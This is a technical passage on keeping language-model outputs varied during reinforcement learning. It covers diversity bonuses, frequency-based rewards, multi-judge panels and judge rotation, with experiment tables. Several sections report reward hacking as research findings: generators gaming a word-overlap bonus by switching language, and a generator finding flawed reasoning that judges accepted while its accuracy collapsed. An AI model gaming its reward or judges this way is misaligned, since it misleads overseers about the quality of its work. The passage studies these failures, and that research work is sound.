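|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six forgiveness stories | 0.9 each | +0.10 | 2/7 | 0.26 each | −0.06 |
| Competent farce | 0.8 | 0.00 | 7/7 | 0.80 | +0.48 |
| Garbled ghost story | 0.2 | −0.60 | 7/7 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

The bonus makes training favor the farce, while the ghost story still becomes less common because its score is so low. In the earlier contest among ten templates, the forgiveness template's reward advantage would now shrink as it spread. Even without a KL penalty, training would end with forgiveness at about 24% of stories and each of the others at about 8%, where all ten earn equal rewards.

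Multiplication can still reward a bad story for being different. A story in a cluster of six keeps only 2/7 of its score, so any unique story that scores above 0.26 gets a higher reward than a forgiveness story that scores 0.9. If the ghost story had scored 0.4, training would have reinforced it and discouraged all six better stories. A designer can prevent this by giving the bonus only to stories above a minimum score. Many reward models also produce negative scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 2/7 raises it to −0.57, so a bad story would get a higher reward for being a copy. Scores therefore need to be non-negative before the bonus applies.

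A contest that produces only ranks would weaken the bonus. Suppose the judge ranks all six forgiveness stories above the farce and puts the ghost story last. The farce's rank reward is 1/7, or 0.14. The bonus leaves that unchanged but reduces the top forgiveness story's reward from 1 to 0.29. The group's mean is then 0.16, so the farce gets a slightly negative advantage even though its score was close to the winners', because ranks don't reflect how close the scores were. Win-or-lose verdicts against a human story suit the bonus better, because losers get 0 however unusual they are, and a winner gets a smaller reward when many others resemble it.

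### What DARLING achieved

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using eight answers per prompt and a scalar reward model to score quality. The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests everyday instructions with GPT-4o as the judge, and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests variety.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
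|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with division restored | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all and raised the win rate further. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DARLING scored 905 and GRPO scored 659. A 70-billion-parameter Llama gave 4.26 distinct answers after DARLING and 2.31 after GRPO. Li and colleagues credit the gains in quality to wider exploration during training.

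The bonus worked this well only with the change to GRPO's division. Restoring the division reduced the number of distinct answers by 2.14, more than the difference between GRPO and DARLING with division. A designer who adds a diversity bonus to an ordinary GRPO run may therefore see much less benefit than these headline results suggest.

The count of distinct answers is not a fully independent test either, because the classifier that supplied the bonus was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's own classifier. A generator that learned to score well with one would probably score well with the other, even where both differ from readers' judgments.

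One published example also suggests that the more varied answers may follow instructions less closely. A user asks for one store that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it justified every suggestion at length.

### Bonuses that reward the wrong difference

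In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a measure that takes less compute, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. The win rate was 53.8%, almost as high as DARLING's, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On creative prompts from another benchmark, GPT-4o judged this version slightly more favorably than DARLING. An evaluator who looked only at judged quality would have had no reason to prefer the classifier.

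In competition mathematics, the generator exploited the wording bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, since other solutions were unlikely to contain the same words. The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
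| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO with wording bonus | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on equivalence labels from a Llama model. A learned classifier is harder to fool than a count of word sequences, but Lee and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen classifier showed that it is still possible. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the variety of story arcs and types of opening has also collapsed under methods meant to preserve diversity. A training run with a diversity bonus therefore needs a second measure, of templates, that is never used in the reward.

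### Paying by frequency

Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO) counts how often each answer occurs. It comes from Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, who tested it first on choosing an item from a list. If the list has $L$ valid items and a fraction $f$ of the valid answers in a group chose item $v$, each of those answers gets

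$$R = 1 - \left(f - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

An answer that is not on the list gets a reward of −1. The rarest valid items get the highest reward, so training pushes the generator toward choosing all valid items equally often.

For the eight stories, suppose there are ten permitted templates and a validity check rejects the garbled ghost story. The six forgiveness stories make up 6/7 of the valid ones, so each gets 0.24, while the farce gets 0.96 and the ghost story gets −1. The formula treats all valid outputs as equally good, so the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.8 no longer matters. Anschel and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it means GAPO can't replace a judge.

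Two Qwen2.5 models were trained on lists of 4 to 12 items, with only a small set of added weights adjusted. The models then chose from lists on new subjects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a measure of distance from an even spread fell from 0.43 to 0.06, where 0 means all items are equally common. The effect carried over to questions without lists, such as "Name one city". Across 500 responses per category, the same model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24.

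Variety also rose in creative writing, although the training examples included none. Across eight kinds of short piece, with 100 outputs of each, the average embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41. It rose from 0.31 to 0.44 for stories of up to 100 words, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for poems.

In the published samples, GAPO made the haikus more varied but left part of their template in place. Nine of the original model's ten haikus began with "Cherry blossoms fall", compared with one of ten after GAPO, when autumn leaves, moonlight and morning dew also appeared. But all twenty haikus contained some form of the word "whisper". The two-line dialogues changed more. Eight of the original ten asked whether someone had finished a report, while those after GAPO covered fireworks, rain and a forgotten anniversary. One of the later dialogues contained the ungrammatical line "Did you how was your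 day?"

The effects on other skills were small and mixed. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. The model may have formatted its answers less consistently without getting worse at mathematics. These tests used subsets of only about 200 questions.

Since GAPO's training lists are easy to produce, one could use the method to diversify a generator's output before training it to win a judged contest. That training might then undo the gain, because its reward would still favor the judge's preferred template. Anschel and colleagues did not test this sequence.

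### Giving every good output the same probability

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) is the reward rescaling that GX-Chen and colleagues derived from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum. It sets a threshold for good outputs and leaves the rewards of all others unchanged. Among the good outputs in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, $z$. Every good output $y$ then receives

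$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and leaves the same value for every good output, so the optimum is a uniform distribution over good outputs.

A stronger KL penalty has a quite different target. Suppose the reference model writes forgiveness stories (reward 0.9) 40% of the time, farces (reward 0.8) 2% of the time and failed stories (reward 0) the other 58%. The table treats each kind of story as a single output. It also includes inverse probability scaling, the method described next, without a KL penalty.

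| Training target | Forgiveness | Farce | Failed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 78.1% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| MARA, $\beta = 0.1$ | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brings back many failed stories but hardly any farces. In this example, no value of $\beta$ raises the share of farces above about 3.3%. MARA produces an even split by raising the farce's reward from 0.8 to 1.20, since $0.1 \times \log 20$ is about 0.30.

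Evidence from reasoning tasks also suggests that a stronger penalty is a poor way to recover lost outputs. In the *ARMOR* (2026) experiments, a larger penalty weight $\beta$ greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, which is the quantity usually penalized. The forward KL divergence, which is high when a model stops producing outputs that the reference model produces, fell much more slowly. The reverse KL divergence in the training log can therefore be low even after the model has dropped some of the reference model's methods.

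MARA's target is a uniform distribution over individual texts, so if a thousand acceptable stories use the forgiveness template and ten are farces, farces make up only about 1% of the target. An ordinary KL penalty keeps a text that the reference model would almost never write from becoming common unless it has a large reward advantage. MARA removes this protection by giving that advantage to any text whose score passes the threshold, including strange texts that pass only because the judge made a mistake.

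In the task where 1 and 2 earned equal rewards, the model learned to produce the two numbers almost equally often in many MARA runs, but settled on one in nearly all ordinary runs. The results were less clear on open-ended chat, where a fixed reward model supplied the scores.

| Training | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity | Score from another reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
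| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version gives much reason to think that the range of answers grew. Neither version raised embedding diversity above GRPO's. Here the threshold for counting an output as good was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so even a weak batch had some good outputs by this measure.

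In one of four molecule-design tests, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for an established method, but its count of broadly different structures was lower, at 59 compared with 67. In the other three tests, the two methods had nearly the same count of different structures. A generator can find more solutions without finding more kinds of solution, just as it can write more stories with the same plot.

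MARA is inexpensive to add where a run already has a KL penalty, because the code then computes the reference probabilities anyway.

### Dividing reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling starts from a different diagnosis. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu study a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, then gradient ascent on the average reward gives

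$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's advantage affects training in proportion to how common the outcome already is. If two outcomes are equally good and some others fail, both have the same positive advantage, but the more common one grows faster. This may explain why generators settled on 1 when 1 and 2 earned the same reward. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable even with equal rewards, but their equation implies that it happens only if some outcomes do worse. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratio between outcomes doesn't change.

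Their correction divides each reward by the outcome's probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. Training then settles where

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so an outcome with twice the reward becomes twice as common. In practice, they estimate the probability from the outcome's share of the current group. A minimum value in the denominator stops very rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

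In the group of eight, forgiveness stories have a share of 0.75, so each one's reward becomes $0.9/0.75 = 1.2$. The farce gets $0.8/0.125 = 6.4$, and the garbled ghost story gets $0.2/0.125 = 1.6$, which is more than a good forgiveness story gets. If the denominator has a minimum of 0.2, the farce gets 4.0 and the ghost story gets 1.0, which puts the ghost story last again.

Weak outputs are a bigger problem in the final distribution. If there are ten kinds of failed story and each scores 0.2, their rewards total 2.0, against 1.7 for the forgiveness story and the farce together, so the target would be 54% failures. The target also depends on where the judge's scale starts. Adding one point to every score makes no difference to ordinary reinforcement learning, but it flattens a distribution proportional to reward. Outputs the designer wants to eliminate should therefore score exactly 0, as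 losing outputs do under win-or-lose verdicts.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. They measured what share of those answers the trained model could produce.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs for genetics | 9.5% | 60.7% |

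These gains are large, averaged over five random seeds, but they came in a setting where a program could check every answer and tell exactly when two were the same. Their molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task, REINVENT, an established method, found one molecule that passed the lower quality threshold, while their method found 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT found 5,433 on a task with the same name. The budgets or implementations may have differed, but the baseline in the newer comparison looks unusually weak.

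The settings also interact in ways that are hard to predict. On causal graphs with a minimum of 0.2, groups of 16 recovered 43.9% of the valid answers, groups of 32 recovered 25.6%, and groups of 64 recovered 42.2%. Larger groups estimate frequencies better but also allow more extreme rewards for rare answers.

For stories, someone must first define what counts as the same outcome. In a group of eight, no two stories are likely to match word for word, so if each counted as its own outcome, each would have a frequency of 1/8 and the correction would change nothing. If stories were grouped by template instead, the method could balance templates but would not protect variety within them. In a small grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the trained policy kept both of two equally good destinations but used only a few of the possible routes to each. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends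 reward-proportional training to continuous outcome spaces, where counting exact repeats would not work.

### Branching while the generator plans

A bonus for difference can't reward a kind of story, such as a farce, that the generator never writes. In *DPWriter*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by changing how the generator samples during training. Their model writes a plan before it reasons and drafts. The plan has five parts: the goal and audience, the information and perspective, the structure, the style, and the presentation. They first fine-tuned the model on 43,000 examples, for which GPT-4.1 supplied the plans.

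During reinforcement learning, the generator writes several versions of the first part of a plan, and the procedure keeps the most varied set. It then continues each of these plans in several ways and keeps one continuation per plan, again choosing for variety. After the last part, the generator completes every remaining plan.

If 2% of a generator's plans are farces, a pool of 32 opening plans has a 48% chance of containing at least one, compared with 15% for an ordinary group of eight. When the procedure narrows the pool to eight plans, choosing for difference makes a farce more likely to be kept. Plans are usually shorter than stories, so the extra sampling takes less computation than writing 32 complete stories. The farce must still score well before training reinforces it.

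DPWriter also adds a bonus for word sequences that appear in no other response, but only when a response's quality score exceeds a threshold. The threshold deals with the garbled ghost story more reliably than multiplication alone, though the bonus still rewards differences in wording.

Cao and colleagues trained models with DPWriter and several alternatives, and used a scalar reward model to score quality. The table gives results on WritingBench, a general test of writing. Higher numbers are better in every column.

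| Training | Qwen quality | Qwen embedding diversity | Llama quality | Llama embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.32 | 9.07 | 5.25 | 12.01 |
| DARLING | 6.23 | 8.82 | 4.57 | 9.31 |
| GAPO | 6.25 | 9.83 | 4.57 | 10.65 |
| DPWriter | 6.43 | 10.45 | 5.31 | 12.03 |

DPWriter had the best quality and diversity on this benchmark for both models, but its lead over GRPO in diversity was negligible for Llama. On another benchmark, the Llama model trained with DPWriter won 29.0% of comparisons, against 21.7% for the one trained with GRPO, but its embedding diversity was slightly lower. The evaluation also used measures of wording and embedding distance, the same kinds that guide the branching and the bonus. Labeling the stories' plots would better test whether different plans lead to different stories.

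In tests by Cao and colleagues, DARLING's embedding diversity was lower than plain GRPO's for both models on all three benchmarks. DARLING had looked strong in its original tests, but those used different models, training prompts and measures, so the new result doesn't refute the original findings. The classifier may also fail on long stories. If it labels nearly every pair of them as different, all the stories receive the same bonus, and the bonus no longer affects which ones training reinforces. A designer can check for this before a run by giving the classifier pairs of stories that readers have assigned to the same template.

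Another alternative in the same comparison gives extra reward to unlikely responses. On one set of creative prompts, it produced the highest embedding diversity of any trained Llama model, at 24.87, but the model won only 2.5% of comparisons, down from 5.4% for the original Llama model. A model can easily produce different responses if quality doesn't matter, so a diversity score means little without a quality score.

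### Competing only within a niche

Bonuses help the farce, but it still has to compete with the forgiveness story. A quality-diversity archive removes that competition. The designer divides possible outputs into niches, for example by template, and the archive stores the best output found so far in each. A new farce competes only with the stored farce and replaces it if it wins. The forgiveness story keeps its place either way.

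When stories compete only within their own niche, a judge that prefers stories about forgiveness to farces 60% of the time can't eliminate farces. The judge's preferences still decide which story wins within each niche, so if it favors stories with windows, the best forgiveness story and the best ghost story may both include a window.

Keeping an archive of outputs doesn't by itself change what the generator writes. To use niches in training, one could compare each new story with stored stories from its own template and reward it for winning. If the stored stories are about as good as the new ones, new stories from every template win about half the time. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds, so the judge's preferences would not eliminate a rare template, but a template that started at 2% would not grow much either. Subtracting each family's average reward, as Zou and colleagues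 did with research ideas, works in a similar way.

Weak niches create a temporary incentive to explore. If the only stored police report is poor, a mediocre new one can beat it and earn a full reward, so police reports become more common until the standard rises. The generator can exploit the same incentive by writing its usual forgiveness story as a list of numbered statements, if the classifier then labels it a police report. A minimum quality score and occasional checks by readers would limit both the rewards for mediocre writing and this mislabeling.

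The size of the niches also matters. If "family story" is a single niche, a story about forgiveness can displace every other kind of family story. If each country is a niche, the archive can fill up with the same reconciliation story set in different countries. A basic archive stores only one winner per niche, so it preserves no variety within a niche.

The stored items can also be prompts for a model whose weights never change. In a debate, one niche might hold the best prompt for arguing from evidence and another the best prompt for arguing from authority. A search procedure would rewrite these prompts and keep the ones that win. The added variety comes from the prompts, so a user who calls the model without them gets the same range of arguments as before.

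Which arguments survive in each niche depends on how the contest scores success. If it rewards persuasion, the evidence niche keeps whichever appeal to evidence convinces the judge most often, even if the evidence is misleading. Rewarding correct verdicts instead keeps the appeal that most often helps the judge reach the right answer, but this scoring requires questions with known answers.

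## Using several judges, and changing judges during training

Bonuses and archives counteract a judge's preferences without changing them. A designer can also change the preferences, by using several judges in one run or by replacing the judge partway through. Whether this preserves variety depends largely on how the training code combines the judges' verdicts, because several common methods produce a single fixed set of preferences again.

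### Averages, minimums and random draws

Suppose two judges score stories from 0 to 1. The first gives the farce 0.9 and the ghost story 0.3, the second does the reverse, and both give the forgiveness story 0.7. Averaging the two judges' scores gives the farce and the ghost story 0.6 each and the forgiveness story 0.7. These averages never change during training, so they work like scores from one fixed judge, and the formula for the KL-penalized optimum still applies. The same is true if the code uses each story's lowest score instead, which gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7.

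Drawing one of the $J$ judges at random for each story looks like a different method, but the expected reward of story $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_j(y)] = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} r_j(y)$$

which is the average again. The draw makes individual updates noisier without changing where training leads.

The designer can instead assign each story to a judge and name that judge in the prompt, so that the generator can learn a separate style for each judge. The table shows the predicted outcomes when the three stories start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$. The last row assumes that users request each judge's style half the time.

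| Reward | Farce | Ghost story | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Second judge alone | 0.2% | 88% | 12% |
| Average, or a random draw | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Lowest score | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Judge named in the prompt | 44% | 44% | 12% |

Averaging the two judges' scores gives a more even spread of stories than using either judge alone, because their opposite preferences partly cancel. It also makes the most common story one that neither judge scores highest. At $\beta = 0.02$, almost 99% of stories would be about forgiveness under averaging, while telling the generator which judge will score it would produce half farces and half ghost stories.

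When a generator is trained on the judges' average reward, the optimal distribution of stories is proportional to the geometric mean of the distributions that are optimal for each judge alone, so a story needs a tolerable score from every judge. If the generator is instead told which judge will score each story, the optimum is the ordinary mean of those distributions, so a high score from one judge is enough. These are predictions from the formula, and a real generator might ignore the judge's name or carry one judge's style over to stories written for another. Naming the judge also protects few styles, because each judge still narrows the stories written for it.

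GRPO's standardization can break the equivalence between averaging judges' scores and drawing one judge at random. Suppose a group contains four forgiveness stories and four farces. One judge gives every forgiveness story 8.1 and every farce 8.0, while another gives every forgiveness story 3 and every farce 9. If the code averages the scores before standardizing them, farces get an advantage of +1 and forgiveness stories get −1. If it draws one judge for the whole group and standardizes that judge's scores, forgiveness stories get +1 under the first judge and −1 under the second. Over many groups these advantages cancel, so neither template gains.

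Standardizing each judge's scores separately gives every judge equal weight, however small the differences between its scores. This protects the forgiveness stories in this example, but it also amplifies the noise from a judge that can barely distinguish the stories. With more than two kinds of story, each judge's weight depends on the other stories in the group, so a text's combined reward is no longer fixed.

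When different judges score different stories in one group, the stories that go to a lenient judge gain an advantage by luck. Standardizing the scores within each judge's share of the group removes this advantage. But if four judges split a group of eight, each reads only two stories, and the higher-scoring one gets +1 and the other −1, however close their original scores were.

### Majority votes on pairs

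When judges vote on pairs, their combined preferences can form a cycle even if each judge has a consistent ranking. Liu and colleagues use the classic example of three judges who rank outputs A, B and C as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No output beats both of the others, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium is a mixture in which, by symmetry, each output has probability one third.

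Averaging the three rankings instead gives every output the same reward, because each comes first, second and third once. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds at the optimum, so a model that starts with 90% A and 5% each of B and C would end with the same shares. Under voting, C would win 92.5% of its matches at those shares, A 50% and B 7.5%, so training would move the generator away from A, first toward C and then, once C had become common, toward B. The generator might circle through the three outputs before settling, or never settle.

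The mixture is fragile, because one judge reversing its preference between two outputs can remove all the variety. If the third judge swaps its top two and ranks the outputs A, C, B, then two judges put A first. A wins every comparison by two votes to one, so the equilibrium is A alone.

Disagreement among the judges also preserves only outputs near the top. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every output in an equilibrium belongs to a top set whose members each beat everything outside it. If the judges disagree about how to rank A, B and C but the majority prefers each of them to a farce, the equilibrium excludes the farce.

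A run can also draw one judge at random for each comparison instead of holding a vote. An output that most judges prefer still wins more than half the time, so without a KL penalty the contest has a single winner in exactly the same cases as with a vote. Under a KL penalty the two methods differ a lot, because a vote discards the minority's verdicts while a random draw counts them in proportion. In the contest among ten templates, suppose two of three judges always prefer forgiveness to the rest, the third never does, and matches among the other nine are even. With a random judge, forgiveness wins two thirds of its matches against other templates, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it ends with a share of 37%. With a majority vote, it wins all of those matches and ends with 94%.

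How the judges' rankings are combined can even determine which output survives. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of five judges rank A first, B second and C third, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for C. Without a penalty, training on votes would leave only C, and training on average ranks would leave only A.

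### How often one output still beats the rest

Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely it is that a panel has a single output that beats all others. For $n$ outputs and $m$ judges, the probability falls in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half of $m$ rounded up. For three judges this is $n^{-1/2}$, so a hundred times as many outputs make a single winner roughly ten times less likely. For five judges the exponent is −2/3, and for seven it is −3/4.

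The rate suggests that large panels rarely agree on a winner, but it is of little use for small numbers of outputs. If three judges rank the outputs at random, direct calculation gives a probability of about $2.78/\sqrt{n} - 2/n$ that there is a winner.

| Outputs | Chance that one beats all the others |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% |

Which row applies depends on what the judges respond to. If they respond mainly to the template and there are ten templates, one template will usually beat all the others, even with three judges whose tastes are unrelated. If they respond to details of individual texts, thousands of outputs compete and one is unlikely to beat all the others, but the mixture that survives could still consist of texts with the same plot.

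The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the rankings. Each judge's strict ranking is drawn independently from a Luce model, which gives every output a positive weight and fills each place in turn by choosing at random from the remaining outputs, with probability proportional to weight. When all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. The weights may differ, but only within limits that stay the same as the number of outputs grows.

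Those limits rule out a strong shared favorite. With 1,000 outputs and weights that differ by at most a factor of ten, no output has more than about a 1% chance of coming first in a given judge's ranking. If all the judges favored consoling endings, a story with one would rank near the top much more often. In larger panels, the result still holds if a few judges don't meet the limits. One judge out of five can have any ranking, provided it is independent of the others, but the published extension allows no such judge in a panel of three.

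### When judges share their errors

Language-model judges often learn from similar data, so their rankings are unlikely to be independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what this does to an average. If each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of the averaged score has variance

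$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging $J$ judges with pairwise correlation $\rho$ reduces variance as much as averaging $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. In one test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

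Measuring how often the judges disagree reveals only the errors that differ between them, which averaging reduces, and not the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the outputs really were that much better.

The same reasoning applies to judges' tastes. Suppose each judge's preference for forgiveness is the sum of a 0.05 advantage that all judges share and an individual part that averages out across judges. A very large panel would remove the individual part but leave the shared 0.05, which is enough to give one of ten templates 58% of the stories at $\beta = 0.02$.

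Afrin and Shihab tested panels of reward models by using them to select answers instead of to train a generator. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the panel picked one. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, though that difference could be chance. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge gave 10.8%, and none of the alternatives clearly beat the plain average. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Panels of five also overrated the chosen answers less than single judges did. About 37% of problems had a correct answer among the 32, and every method missed most of these.

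In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a generator, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against a panel. The generator solved school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With a copy of the generator as the evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with an answer key. When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

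They then averaged the log-probabilities from the generator itself and from frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Averaging logarithms lets a very low probability from one judge pull the result down sharply. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. The panel's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but the same late collapse followed because the generator had found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

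Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts prevented most of the damage and reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that a little outside information may protect against shared errors better than several extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts measured accuracy and reward but not variety. However, they read outputs from late in the single-evaluator run and found increasingly formulaic reasoning and emphatic stock claims that the answer was correct, so the collapse probably included some loss of variety.

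### A jury that removed a category

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) comes closer to measuring what kinds of output a panel removes. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0.5 for "I don't know", and 0 for a rejected answer.

The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the untrained model answered correctly. One judge, set to accept only 35% of all answers, rejected eleven of these twelve correct answers. On questions not used in training, a Llama model trained against this judge answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had given correctly before training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

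To test whether those twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only the twelve. Llama refused 5% of the prompts about unseen former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Changing twelve verdicts was enough to produce the generalization across prompts that the formula for the optimum leaves out.

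A majority vote of five judges from different developers didn't help. At the same strictness, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and its models refused most of the category.

| Reward | Qwen model: known capitals refused | Llama model: known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four single judges | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five judges | 85% | 95% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |

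The last row is a control in which the models answered "I don't know" about as often overall as those trained with the judges. For the Qwen model, the jury did more damage than any single one of the four judges. When one judge rejected a correct answer from the same set of questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. When judges share a tendency like this, combining their votes makes the verdicts nearly uniform.

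The jury might do better at a more lenient setting, where the judges differ more. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama models trained with two of the judges refused about 40% of the former-state capitals, while those trained with the other two refused 3% and 7%. Yue and Vance report the jury's effect only at the strict setting.

Differences between judges also carried over to the models trained with them. Yue and Vance compared pairs of judges on correct answers that one rejected and the other accepted. In 43 of 44 comparisons, the model trained with the rejecting judge refused such answers more often on new questions. Models trained with judges that really disagree can therefore produce different outputs.

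Overall accuracy and refusal rates hid the lost category, just as average reward can hide a lost template. But replacing a category of answers with "I don't know" differs from replacing farces with stories about forgiveness, and Yue and Vance did not test open-ended writing. The main results of all three studies concern accuracy, exploitation or refusals, and none shows whether a panel of judges preserves more kinds of story.

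### Changing the instructions or the judge

An easy way to vary the judge is to keep the same model and change its instructions. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that draws a judge prompt at random for each call so that a generator can't adapt to one fixed wording. The library also has the judge rank a batch of outputs together and, separately, caps the score of any answer that shares no words with the retrieved documents.

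Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for evaluation, because they consider calling it on every output during training too slow for the small benefit. In their main case study, they train a legal search agent with rewards for correct answers, coverage of the evidence and few searches. The study doesn't compare random prompts with a fixed one, so it doesn't show how much the rotation contributes.

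The averaging argument also applies to the judge's prompts. A generator trained against ten prompts, chosen at random, learns to score well on their average. This should help with biases caused by the question's wording, like the one that made a Zephyr model prefer scrambled stories when asked which was more creative. But if a preference for consoling endings comes from the judge's weights, it will probably appear under all ten prompts, and rotating them won't remove it.

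A scheduled replacement uses one judge for a while and then another. What happens depends on the length of each phase. Suppose forgiveness and farce start out equally likely. The first judge gives forgiveness an advantage of 0.1, and the second gives the same advantage to the farce. In an idealized update with step size $\eta$, the log odds $L$ of forgiveness against the farce change at each step by

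$$\eta\,(\Delta_t - \beta L)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the current judge's reward gap, either 0.1 or −0.1. The generator adapts to a new judge over roughly $1/(\eta\beta)$ steps. If the judges alternate in phases of $T$ steps, the log odds eventually swing between plus and minus

$$\frac{0.1}{\beta}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\eta\beta T}{2}\right)$$

The next table gives the results for $\beta = 0.02$, with phase length in units of $1/(\eta\beta)$ steps.

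| Phase length | Forgiveness after the first judge's phase | Forgiveness after the second judge's phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

If the judges alternate in short phases, the generator stays close to the result of training on their average, so rotation adds little over choosing judges at random. If the phases are long, the generator's output narrows toward one judge's preferences and then toward the other's. The stories at the end of each phase are nearly all alike, but an evaluator who checked only how the most common template changed over the whole run might mistake those changes for variety.

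Under the idealized update, a rare template can also always recover. But when farces make up 0.8% of stories, only about 6% of groups of eight contain one, so the second judge may have no farce to reward for many steps. In the ten-template contest at $\beta = 0.01$, each losing template's share fell to 0.0045%. If farces fell to that share, only about one group in 2,750 would contain one.

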